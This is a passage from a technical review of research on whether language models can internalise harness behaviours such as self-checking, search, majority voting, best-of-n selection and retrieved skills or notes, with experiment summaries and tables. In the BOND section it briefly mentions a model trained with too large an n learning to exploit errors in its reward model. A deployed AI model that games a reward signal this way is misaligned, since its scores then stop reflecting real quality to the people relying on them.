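A model can also check its work inside a single reply, before it commits to an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* showed that reinforcement learning can bring out this habit. At one point in training, the model's use of the word "wait" during reflection rose suddenly. In one reply printed in the paper, the model stops partway through squaring both sides of an equation and starts to re-evaluate the problem step by step.

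The growth also depended on the maximum reply length. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek-AI doubled it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and reply length jumped. Accuracy rose as the model did more checking, but the checks may not have caused the improvement, because training changed many other things in the model at the same time.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated the causal question using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before this training, Qwen was already more likely than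 Llama to check results, abandon failing attempts, set subgoals and work backwards from the target.

Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed these habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as solutions with right ones, so the gain didn't depend on correct answers. When they instead replaced the reasoning with placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at roughly 30–35%. Extra tokens alone were not enough, so the experiment is good evidence of a procedural gain, although it covers only one game and two small models.

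The starting habits matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes does. Gandhi and colleagues sampled four attempts per puzzle. If a model backtracks in 10% of its attempts, about 34% of these groups of four contain an example of backtracking that could earn a reward. At 0.1%, only 0.4% do. A harness could help by making a rare habit common enough to reinforce. The examples need not come from the target task, since Llama also caught up with Qwen after further training on mathematical web pages selected to contain more of these habits.

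After Llama was fine-tuned on examples containing all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal-setting and working backwards. Subgoals may be of little use in such a short puzzle. Still, a model that has learned from a harness to decompose problems could lose the habit if later training doesn't reward it.

Qwen's checking also became harder to see. Earlier in training it wrote out its judgements, for instance that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. Counting written checks to measure internalisation could therefore miss some of the checking that a model still does.

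### What an outside plan or check can still add

Huang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues tested models that had not learned to reason at length, so their numbers don't carry over directly to models that already check their work. The formula for self-checking suggests that an outside loop should help these newer models less. Suppose checks inside the chain of thought raise a model's accuracy from 70% to 85%. An outside loop then helps only if r is more than 5.7 times h, up from 2.3 times before. The model has also already looked for the remaining errors and missed them, so r has probably fallen. A second call to the same model is more promising if it includes new information, such as the result of running the code.

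The evidence for this prediction is indirect, because neither of the two relevant results isolates checking. Reattaching the plan-then-solve harness lowered the trained model's average by 0.4 points. The Stanford legal harness, which includes a step for checking and repairing drafts, helped a small model but hurt GPT-5.5. Kumar and colleagues also showed that training can make a model benefit more from reviewing its answer, so a stronger model need not always gain less from doing so.

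An outside plan may stay useful for longer in tasks that take many turns. The coding harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) stores the plan separately from the conversation. The model updates the plan with a tool, and the harness adds the current version to the input on later turns. The study switches this component on and off while keeping the rest of the harness fixed, and notes that this measures the effect of a persistent plan, not of planning as a way of reasoning. A model that plans well in its chain of thought could still benefit from a stored plan, because what it wrote on an early turn may no longer be in its context a hundred turns later. Training the model to plan wouldn't necessarily replace this benefit, because it comes from memory.

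Such distinctions are hard to test in many harnesses. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) reports that harnesses in commercial use routinely combine planning with reflection, revision and tracking what the agent believes about its surroundings in one loop. Removing "planning" from such a loop can easily remove some of the others too.

How well a student can internalise a harness also depends on the number of calls the harness makes. Plan-then-solve makes only two, and a student trained on it has room to write out both the plan and the solution. With longer harnesses, the computational limits that Gai and colleagues describe can restrict what a student can do, however well it has learned to plan and check.

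## Search and voting over many attempts

A search harness may make dozens or hundreds of calls, compared with two for plan-then-solve. It keeps a record of partial solutions, extends the promising ones and drops the rest, so each call depends on the results of earlier calls. Gai and colleagues argue that a model of the same size often can't do this work without the harness, even if each call is easy for it. Their argument, published in October 2026, is the main objection to the view that training can internalise any harness that adds no outside information. Voting and best-of-n selection also use many calls, but their attempts don't depend on one another, so these methods seem easier to train into a model.

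### Copying a search on two small tasks

Gai and colleagues began with transformers of about 0.68 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch many times. One task was to write valid strings of 64 brackets, using four kinds of bracket that must close in the right order. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. They tested the models on familiar problems, which resembled the training data, and on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar bracket problems used the brackets in different proportions, and the unfamiliar Sokoban problems tended to need longer solutions.

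One of their harnesses backtracks. After the model proposes a step, a verifier estimates the probability that the model would go on to finish correctly. If this probability was V before the step and is V′ after it, the harness undoes the step with probability 1 − V′/V or a small fixed probability, whichever is larger. For example, if a step cuts the chance of solving a puzzle from 80% to 20%, the harness undoes it three times out of four.

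The other harness uses A* search, a standard method for finding short routes. It keeps a queue of board positions and always continues from the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of moves so far and h is the distance from the box to the target. From each position, it considers only the model's two most likely moves. With this harness, the small model solved about 99% of familiar Sokoban puzzles and 98% of unfamiliar ones.

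Gai and colleagues then trained students of the same size on the harnesses' traces. Students that started from scratch did worse than the base model, which had learned from ordinary solutions and had no harness. Those that started from the base model stayed close to its score. Gai and colleagues varied the number of traces from 1,000 to 20,000, the length of training, the format of the traces, the source of the puzzles and the share of ordinary solutions, but no same-size student matched its harness. Adding ordinary solutions reversed the drop in score caused by the traces, but didn't lift the student above the base model.

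Part of the backtracking result may come from an uneven comparison. In some versions, the verifier estimates V by letting the model finish the problem and counting successes. It used one completion per estimate to produce the training traces but 1,000 for evaluation, so these students were trained on a much noisier harness than the one they were compared with. The A* harness has no such mismatch, but its students also did worse than the harness.

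The students also learned only by imitation. Gai and colleagues justify this by citing a proof that imitation is optimal when the student has enough capacity. By that reasoning, the failure of imitation would suggest that the students had too little capacity. But imitation also failed for the Stanford legal agent, and reinforcement learning brought a model of the same size close to that agent's harness score. The sweeps show that more or different imitation data doesn't help, but not whether on-policy training would.

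### Larger students, simpler harnesses and longer chains

Larger students learned more from the same traces, which is the best evidence that capacity matters. Gai and colleagues trained students with between 0.1 million and several million parameters while keeping the model inside the harness at 0.68 million. With backtracking on Sokoban, the largest students outperformed the harness on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. With A* search, larger students narrowed the gap with the harness from 65 to 13 percentage points but did not close it.

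They also tried a simpler harness on the bracket task. Whenever a verifier flags the latest bracket as a mistake, the program deletes the last four tokens and the model writes them again. The student learns to produce a special backtrack token, and a minimal program then deletes four tokens for it. Gai and colleagues conclude that a same-size student can match this harness on familiar strings. Their full results, with a harness whose verifier is always right, support a weaker claim:

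| Valid strings (%) | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 94.7 | 65.0 |
| Base model in the harness | 99.6 | 87.3 |
| Student without backtracking | 95.7 | 47.0 |
| Student using its own backtrack token | 97.0 | 67.7 |

The student retained 47% of the harness's gain on familiar strings, where the harness added only five points, and 12% on unfamiliar ones. It was one of the better students because a quarter of its traces came from the unfamiliar distribution. It learned to backtrack, but it had to detect its own mistakes without the perfect verifier, which was a large part of what the harness supplied.

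Gai and colleagues trained three-layer transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. For example, (3 + 4) × 5 becomes 7 × 5 and then 2. The models wrote the first L steps of the calculation and then the answer. The harness sampled 16 candidates for each step, and a perfect verifier picked out a correct one. The longer chain of thought, with more steps written out, worked best.

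With the harness, accuracy was high for every L. Without it, accuracy was far lower for small L, jumped between L = 18 and L = 19, and then matched the harness. At L = 18, the model still has to combine two operations to give the answer, while at L = 19 only one remains. The model apparently needed to write down almost every step. It learned those steps from correct worked solutions, not from the harness's traces, so the experiment shows that a long chain can replace the harness but doesn't show that a model can learn such a chain from those traces.

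### An 85-call harness for competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues then tested Qwen3-1.7B on competition problems with a harness called Branching, which arranges calls in a tree. The model first solves the problem several times independently. It then reads these attempts in groups and writes a new solution for each group. This repeats until one solution remains. A tree with groups of four and three rounds of merging takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

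The model solved about 31% of the 500 test problems in a single attempt and 43.6% with the 85-call harness. Students trained to write a whole tree as one transcript levelled off at about 36%, retaining roughly 40% of the harness's gain. They recovered most of the gain when the trees were small, but only the harness kept improving as the trees grew. At three levels of merging, the students' accuracy collapsed.

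Training more of the model's weights made little difference, but a student based on the larger Qwen3-4B beat the harness. Gai and colleagues take this as evidence that internalising a harness can require a larger model. However, the larger model was probably better at mathematics to begin with, and they don't report its score before training, so we can't tell how much it learned from the harness.

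When a model already reasons at length, the transcript of a search can exceed its context window. QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs. Its developers' harness raised its score on a proof benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens. Gai and colleagues tried smaller Branching trees on QED-Nano and found no clear gain from those with five to seven calls. A tree with 40 calls did give a clear gain, but its full trace ran to about 1.4 million tokens, over five times the model's context window. A student could not learn to reproduce that trace in one reply, although it might learn from a shortened version.

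### Why easy steps can add up to a hard problem

Gai and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on reachability, the problem of deciding whether a route exists from point s to point t in a network of one-way connections. For example, a network might have six points, s, a, b, c, d and t, with connections s→a, s→b, a→c, c→a, b→d and d→t. A harness can solve this by breadth-first search, which finds every point one step from s, then every point two steps away, and so on. It uses the model only to check whether a particular connection exists, and it doesn't revisit points it has already reached.

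| Round | Searches from | Lookups | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 5 | a, b |
| 2 | a, b | 6 | c, d |
| 3 | c, d | 2 | t |

After 13 lookups, the harness has found a route. If b→d were missing, the third round would search from c alone and find nothing new, so the answer would be no. Each lookup reads one entry in a table of connections, and the program handles everything else by recording which points it has reached. A student without the harness gets the whole table and has to combine the entries itself.

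Complexity theory describes the difference by asking how the necessary work grows with the length of the input, n. The theorem uses these classes of problem:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only as fast as some fixed power of n. Looking up one connection is in AC⁰.
- TC⁰ allows the same circuits to use gates that detect whether most of their inputs are on, which lets them count. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a TC⁰ circuit can simulate one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers.
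- NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to log n if it is allowed to guess, and if one lucky series of guesses is enough for a yes. Reachability is in NL because the machine can guess a route point by point, remembering only where it is and how many steps it has taken.

Reachability is also one of the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that an AC⁰ circuit can translate any other NL problem into it. If a TC⁰ circuit could decide reachability, TC⁰ would therefore contain all of NL, which complexity theorists widely believe is false. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can decide reachability for every input in one forward pass, although a harness can do so using only simple lookups.

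The theorem also covers students that write a short chain of thought, with a length proportional to log n. There are few enough possible chains of this length that a circuit can check them all in parallel. For an input of 1,023 symbols and a chain of ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but their number still grows only as a fixed power of n. Checking them all adds two layers to the circuit, so the student stays within TC⁰.

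This argument does not apply to a chain as long as the input, because there would then be 2¹⁰²³ possible chains. A chain about twice as long as the input could also carry out the search, with the model writing down after each round which points it has reached and which are new. For N points, this takes at most N rounds of about 2N tokens each, and the table of connections has N² entries. The model can work out each new list from the previous one by simple lookups. Gai and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains can add this kind of power, and cite research on transformers that run graph search and other standard algorithms in their chain of thought.

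The theorem therefore doesn't limit a model that can reason for thousands of tokens, and it doesn't directly explain the experiments, in which the students wrote out entire search traces. It also concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't rule out a network that handles every five-by-five puzzle but fails on larger ones. The small students may have failed because two layers couldn't reliably carry out individual steps, such as finding the lowest f in a long queue, or because mistakes accumulated over the trace.

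### Removing the written steps gradually

Tsilivis and colleagues studied the same limit from the opposite direction, by training transformers to write fewer and fewer steps until they gave only the answer. Most of their tasks were counters. A counter of order 5 starts at 0, adds each input in turn and keeps the remainder after division by 5, so the inputs 3, 4 and 2 take it to 3, then 2, then 4. The model received 15, 20 or 25 inputs and had to give the final state.

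Transformers trained only on the final states failed to learn the task, while those trained to write every intermediate state learned it easily. Tsilivis and colleagues then kept training the models that had learned the task, removing the intermediate states from the training texts one at a time, starting with the earliest. Many of these models came to answer correctly in over 95% of tests without writing any intermediate states, and nearly all the others did no better than guessing.

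The order of removal mattered. On counters of order 3, 5 and 7, about a third of the runs succeeded when the earliest states were removed first, and none did when the latest were removed first. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that removing the earliest states first keeps the hard part of the calculation at a fixed position in the text. Removing the latest states first moves it at every stage, so the network has to keep relearning where to do it.

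The successful models probably didn't run the original procedure silently. Most had only four layers, too few to perform 25 steps in sequence, and even some one-layer models succeeded. For a given number of parameters, making the network wider helped more than making it deeper. A network can take a shortcut on this task by adding all the inputs at once and finding the remainder at the end. This is compatible with the reachability theorem, because TC⁰ circuits can add and count well.

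Counters of prime order were harder to internalise, with orders 11 and 13 succeeding less often than 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can split some counters into smaller ones that run in parallel. A counter of order 15, for example, splits into counters of order 3 and 5, so the network's width need only grow with 3 + 5 = 8. A counter of order 11 can't be split. They conjecture that smaller representations are easier to learn, but this doesn't explain the result for 16. Their construction can't split 16, because it is a power of a single prime, and needs more width for it than for 11 or 13.

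Many of the models that answered directly also lost accuracy when Tsilivis and colleagues made large numbers more common in the inputs, while models that wrote out every state performed almost as well as before. In the two runs they show in detail, accuracy on these unfamiliar inputs fell further as they removed more of the chain. A model that is accurate on familiar inputs may therefore have learned a shortcut that works only for inputs like those in training, instead of internalising the procedure.

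This loss isn't inevitable. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can internalise a related task perfectly. The model must report whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are on, without being told which bits count. Learning this directly from the answers is believed to be computationally hard. At each stage of removal, the model learns to add one more relevant bit to a sum, until it can answer correctly for every possible input. But the proof assumes that part of the network already turns a sum into "odd" or "even", whereas the models in the experiments had to learn such operations themselves.

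A more practical remedy is to train the model so that it can still write the long chain. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of short and long chains, with a token in the prompt that set the answer's length. The model could then answer directly or write out every step, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar inputs when it wrote out the steps. A developer could use the short form for routine questions and the long form for inputs that look unusual.

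### Training on the majority vote

A voting harness samples many answers to the same question and returns the most common one. This adds attempts without making any of them longer, and it can't replace a long chain on every problem. Gai and colleagues cite a proof, which rests on a conjecture, that one long chain can solve a connectivity problem that a vote over many short chains cannot. But voting should be easier to internalise than search, because the winning answer is one the model already tends to give.

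Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the x¹⁰ problem, 40, in 35% of its attempts and 39 in 25%, and scatters the rest over many other numbers. A vote over a large number of attempts will almost always pick 40. To match the vote in a single attempt, the model only has to be trained to give its most common answer every time. If the percentages for 40 and 39 were swapped, the same training would lower its accuracy from 25% to zero.

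*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning, without an answer key. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and each answer earns 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. The training questions are the test questions themselves. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

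At the start of training, the majority answer was right on about 37% of the AIME problems. Voting had therefore added about 24 points to the model's score. Training added 27 points without voting, a retained share of 113%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the trained model beat the original vote by about one problem. On problems from the AMC competition, a smaller model's single answers ended more than 20 points above its original 16-way vote. Zuo and colleagues explain that the votes improve as the model does, so the training signal improves too. Voting still helped the trained models.

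The gain may not all come from voting, however. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. This small difference suggests that many of its failures had little to do with the mathematics. After training, its average reply to the easiest problems fell from 2,339 tokens (the limit was 3,072) to 624, and its accuracy on them rose to 71.2%. The model may have learned mainly to finish its answers and present them properly. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier research found improvements even with spurious rewards, so a run with random rewards would be a useful control. The model did not just memorise the majority answers, because in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, training on one benchmark also raised scores on others.

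They also try to explain why training works on AIME when the majority answer is usually wrong. Only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned 0. However, training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct. Suppose that three of ten attempts give 39, one gives the correct answer, 40, and the other six give six different wrong answers. Six of the ten rewards are correct, but training reinforces only 39.

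Later papers focus on this weakness. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more common in the next vote. It checks answers with an outside tool, which adds evidence that the model's own votes can't provide. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most common answer to a complex problem is often wrong, and that keeping only that answer discards information from the other attempts. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong.

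### Distilling best-of-n selection

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies, a separate reward model scores them, and the harness returns the highest-scoring one instead of taking a vote. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) trained a model to produce replies like the selected ones in a single attempt. The reward model is fixed before training, so the way it scores replies is static information that the student can learn.

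They start from a formula for how selection changes the probability of each reply. Let p be the share of the model's replies to a prompt that score no higher than reply y. If the model almost never writes the same reply twice, then:

probability of y under best-of-n ≈ n · pⁿ⁻¹ · (original probability of y)

Best-of-n sampling with n = 8 makes the very best reply eight times as likely and a reply of median quality 8 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.06 times as likely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a similar exact expression, which several distillation methods use. Because selection only multiplies the model's original probabilities, a reply that the model would never write keeps a probability of zero.

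Sessa and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can reach exactly this distribution. The reward for a reply is roughly log p, and a penalty of strength 1/(n − 1), which weakens as n grows, keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Best-of-n is therefore a more natural training target than A* search, whose result depends on a long series of decisions that the student must reproduce.

Sampling a large number of replies (n) for each prompt during training would take a lot of computation, so Sessa and colleagues use a small n and repeat the training. If a model has already learned to give the best of two replies, choosing the better of two of its replies is equivalent to choosing the best of four from the original model. Ten perfect rounds would correspond to the best of 1,024, although the trained model still writes only one reply. In a summarisation experiment, the reward soon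 stopped improving when n was fixed at 4, 8 or 16, but kept rising with the repeated version. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n leads the model to exploit errors in the reward model.

Google used this method to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1. In the main experiments, it achieved higher rewards than other training methods for the same amount of drift from the original model. These experiments don't compare the trained model with live best-of-n sampling on reward, so they don't show what share of the sampling gain the model retained. The tasks were also limited to summaries and conversation, where many different replies are acceptable. On a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to find but easy to check, a trained model would have to find the answer on its first attempt, which may require much more computation than one reply allows.

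### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much a network can learn from a search and how much the search can still add. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, running 1,600 simulations per move during training, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone.

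These better moves become training targets. The program plays against itself using the search, and the network learns to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which supplies better targets for the next round. Tsilivis and colleagues treat this as an example of internalisation, since the network is trained to produce in one pass what previously took a search.

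Silver and colleagues rated the final programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone, choosing each move in a single pass, was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that did use search, so it had absorbed a great deal. But putting the search back added 2,130 Elo points. A 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, or odds of three to one. If every further 200 points triples those odds, the full program would be favoured by more than 100,000 to one against its own network.

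The retained share would be misleading here. The network began with random weights, so a search guided by it would have played badly, and the trained network would easily beat that search without any search of its own. The retained share would therefore be far more than 100% of the original gain. The reattachment gain is still very large, because a better network also makes the search better. A harness that still helps after training may therefore have taught the model a lot.

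Human Go players learn early about ladders, forced sequences of captures that can run across the whole board. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. A likely reason is that reading a ladder means following many moves in order, which is easy for a person who works through them one at a time but hard for a network that has to judge the outcome in a single pass.

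## Instructions, skills and notes supplied from outside

The text a harness retrieves may contain information the model lacks, or it may describe a method the model could learn. A shopping agent might fetch the current price of a lamp, which nobody can train into a model in advance. It might also fetch a note that reads "discard every product that breaks a firm requirement, then compare the rest", which a model can learn to do without the reminder. *Harness-Zero* provides limited evidence of such learning, as its trained model recovered behaviours that had come from skill and memory files.

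The basic technique dates from 2021, when Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a long prompt containing example conversations with a helpful and honest assistant. They then trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it would with the prompt, and called this context distillation. In 2022, Snell, Klein and Zhong extended the technique to task instructions, worked examples and written-out reasoning. Zhao and colleagues apply the same principle, but a harness builds a new context for each question.

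### Training with skills and testing without them

Agent developers now store many of their instructions as skills. A skill is a short written guide, sometimes with scripts attached, that the harness adds to the context when the guide seems relevant. Three papers from 2026 use skills during reinforcement learning and then test the model without them. All three use the shopping site WebShop and the household game ALFWorld, which has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it away.

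*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) withdraws the skills over three stages of training. ALFWorld has six skill files, and the stages allow at most six, three and zero of them. Every ten training steps, the program tests the current model on tasks that match each file, with and without skills. It drops the files that don't raise the score, ranks the others by how much they help and keeps as many as the stage allows. The last stage allows no files, so the model earns rewards only for what it does without them.

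*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its own skills. The model first practises without skills, then summarises its successful attempts as strategies, each with a condition for using it. One strategy might be to pick up the target object as soon as it is visible and within reach. The program runs the same task with and without the retrieved skills and calculates Δ, the difference in average return. It promotes a skill only if the running average of Δ is high enough.

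In SIRI's final phase, the model learns to reproduce skill-guided actions when the skill is absent from its context. It copies an action only if Δ was positive for that task and the action did better than comparable ones. Actions that did better get more weight. The model doesn't copy the reasoning around an action, because that reasoning might refer to the missing skill. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues at the same time.

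*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) changes how reinforcement learning assigns credit. The model attempts each task eight times, at first four times with the skill and four without. Suppose three attempts succeed with the skill and one succeeds without it. If credit is measured against the average of all eight, every success earns the same amount, 1.0 in standard units, whether or not it needed the skill.

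SKILLC adds a second term that compares each attempt only with the others made under the same condition. It also adds a correction, C, to the unaided attempts and subtracts it from the aided ones. If C is 0.5 and the second term has a weight of 0.4, the credit for each success becomes:

- unaided: 1.0 + 0.4 × (1.73 + 0.5) ≈ 1.89;
- aided: 1.0 + 0.4 × (0.58 − 0.5) ≈ 1.03.

As the gap between aided and unaided attempts closes, the correction shrinks and the program makes fewer aided attempts. On ALFWorld, the program eventually retires the skill.

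### How much the skills contributed

The table compares each trained model with one trained by reinforcement learning without any skills. SKILLC has two such baselines. GRPO, the method it builds on, scores lower than GiGPO, which also assigns credit to individual steps.

| Success rate (%) | Reinforcement learning, never had skills | Trained with skills, skills attached | Trained with skills, skills removed |
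|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL0, ALFWorld, 3B model | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| SKILL0, WebShop, 3B model | 56.3 | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| SKILL0, WebShop, 7B model | 59.3 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| SIRI, ALFWorld, 7B model | 90.8 | – | 93.0 |
| SIRI, WebShop, 7B model | 72.8 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| SKILLC, ALFWorld, 7B model | 77.6 / 90.8 | – | 90.6 |
| SKILLC, WebShop, 7B model | 66.1 / 72.8 | – | 74.0 |

Removing the skills did no harm in these experiments only because training had prepared the model for it. When Lu and colleagues kept all six files in the context throughout training, removing them lowered the score by 12.3 points. The 80.5% for SIRI comes from the model before the copying phase, when removing the skills lowered its score to 71.9%. That is slightly below the 72.8% from reinforcement learning without skills, so the model had used the skills without learning them.

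The retained share is almost meaningless here because the skills helped the untrained models so little. On ALFWorld, they raised the untrained 3B model from 17.6% to 23.8%. The trained model scores 87.9% without skills, which would give a retained share of over 1,100%. Reinforcement learning without skills accounts for about 61 of the 70 points gained, so the skills account for at most 10.

The evidence is strongest for SIRI on WebShop, where it beat the reinforcement learning method it was built on by 8.5 points with the larger model and 7.7 points with the 1.5B model. On ALFWorld, the gains were only 2.2 points for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller.

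SKILLC beats GRPO by 13 points on ALFWorld, but GiGPO reaches practically the same score as SKILLC without using skills. Better credit for individual steps therefore raised the score about as much as skills and paired attempts did together. The GiGPO scores in the two papers are identical on every ALFWorld task type, which suggests that both papers reuse published results, so differences in set-up could explain some of the smaller gaps.

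SKILL0's gains depend on details of the schedule. When the program checked the skills every 20 steps instead of every 10, the ALFWorld score fell to 78.1%, level with the baseline. On seven question sets that the model answers with a search tool, Lu and colleagues report an average lead of 6.6 points for the 3B model, but most of this comes from one set, Bamboogle, where it scores 63.7% against 24.0%. On the other six, the lead averages one point, and a text-based GRPO model that never had skills scores higher than both models.

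### When a skill adds nothing

A shrinking gap between aided and unaided scores usually suggests that the model has learned the skill, but the gap is also zero when the skill never helped. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of both from ALFWorld. On tasks of moving one object, unaided success rose from 66% to 81% and the benefit of the skills fell by more than half. On tasks with two objects, the skills never helped, although unaided success rose from 16% to 39% through practice. On cleaning tasks, the skills remained useful throughout, and unaided success stayed between 21% and 32%.

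*Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters to people who maintain skill libraries. If a model scores 90% on a task with or without a skill, it probably doesn't need the skill. If it scores 10% both ways, the gain is also zero, but the model can't do the task. A published rule retires a skill when the gain is within ten points of zero. When *Beyond Gain* tested Qwen3.6-27B on one task per skill, this rule retired 57.5% of the skills in the second situation.

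Wang and colleagues instead recommend retiring a skill only if the model scores at least 80% without it. When they judged skills on one task and checked the verdict on another, this rule wrongly retired 14% of the skills for tasks the model couldn't do, while the published rule wrongly retired 45%. A high unaided score can also mean that the task was too easy to need the skill, so they trust the score only if the skill helps some other model on the same task. Nearly half of the high scores failed this check. The verdicts also differed between models, so a library can't retire a skill for every model just because one has learned it.

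### Notes and procedures that still help after training

In *Towards Effective Experiential Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model both to use notes and to work without them. In their method, Dual Guidance Optimization, a separate model reads earlier attempts at mathematics problems and writes short notes on what to do or avoid in a given situation. The model being trained then practises through reinforcement learning, with notes provided for all the questions in the first round, half in the second and a quarter in the third.

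After each round, the model rewrites its note-guided solutions to remove mentions of the notes. The original model trains on a mixture of these rewritten solutions and unaltered ones, and then starts the next round. The table gives average scores on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Average score (%) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 29.36 | 30.14 | 36.45 |
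| Dual Guidance Optimization, no notes | 30.34 | 32.41 | 38.04 |
| Dual Guidance Optimization, notes and repeated attempts | 36.51 | 39.38 | 44.78 |

Without notes, the trained models beat plain reinforcement learning by only one to two points. Attaching the notes added another six or seven points, but those scores also used more computation, with up to five rounds of attempts at each problem. After the first round, the notes come from the model's own attempts at the same problem in the previous round. They work like intermediate results and could not have been stored in a library before the question was asked. Much of this gain therefore probably comes from computation, and a fair test would allow the same number of attempts without notes.

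Bai and colleagues deliberately preserved the ability to use notes, so a remaining benefit from notes doesn't mean that this training failed. Notes from past attempts at the same AIME problems raised the score of their 8B model by 37.9% in relative terms, and that of an 8B model trained with plain reinforcement learning by 18.9%. Notes from unrelated problems made almost no difference to their 8B model.

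Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, made a better-matched comparison using a much larger store, called Reasoning Memory. They split published reasoning traces into subquestions and wrote a short procedure for each, producing 32 million entries. When a model starts to think about a new problem, the harness inserts a sentence prompting it to write a search query. The model then makes separate attempts with different retrieved procedures, and the harness favours the attempts with shorter reasoning, since long reasoning often indicates uncertainty.

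Three models already trained for long reasoning averaged 50.0% on their own across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. With 30 attempts and a similar preference for short answers, but no procedures, they averaged 54.9%. Adding the procedures raised this to 59.8%. About half of the gain therefore came from extra attempts and selection, and half from the procedures.

Outside procedures were evidently still useful to models trained to reason. But Wu and colleagues didn't train these models on the store, so the result doesn't show whether the models could learn the procedures. The procedures may also supply some static information, because an entry can include a formula or theorem along with instructions for applying it.

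A smaller model may fail to use a procedure that helps a larger one. In *From Execution to Capability*, Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026) wrote procedures for scientific programming by comparing a model's successful and failed attempts. One procedure is to check that arrays have compatible shapes before combining them. They had a 27B model write solutions with the procedures in its context, and trained a 9B model on the resulting code alone. They trained a control model on solutions the 27B model wrote without the procedures.

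| Problems solved (%) | Without procedures | With procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 27B model | 14.99 | 21.25 |
| 9B model, untrained | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 9B model, control | 13.75 | 10.75 |
| 9B model, trained on procedure-guided solutions | 20.00 | 13.75 |

The procedures gave the untrained 9B model no overall gain, so there was no initial gain to retain. The model benefited only after the 27B model had turned the advice into working code. Adding the procedures back to the trained 9B model's prompts then lowered its score by 6.25 points. The control also lost 3 points, although its training solutions hadn't drawn on the procedures, so some of the harm may come from training on prompts without procedures and then adding them at test time. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the 9B model had internalised the procedures and no longer needed the text.

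Most of the improvement was on problems that Dong and colleagues had used during development. On 30 problems not used in development, the procedure-guided model solved three, the control solved two and the untrained model solved one. On the smaller steps within those 30 problems, the procedure-guided model scored 27.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 29.3%. The study provides stronger evidence that models differ in how well they use written advice than that the advice became a general skill.

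### General habits and rare recipes

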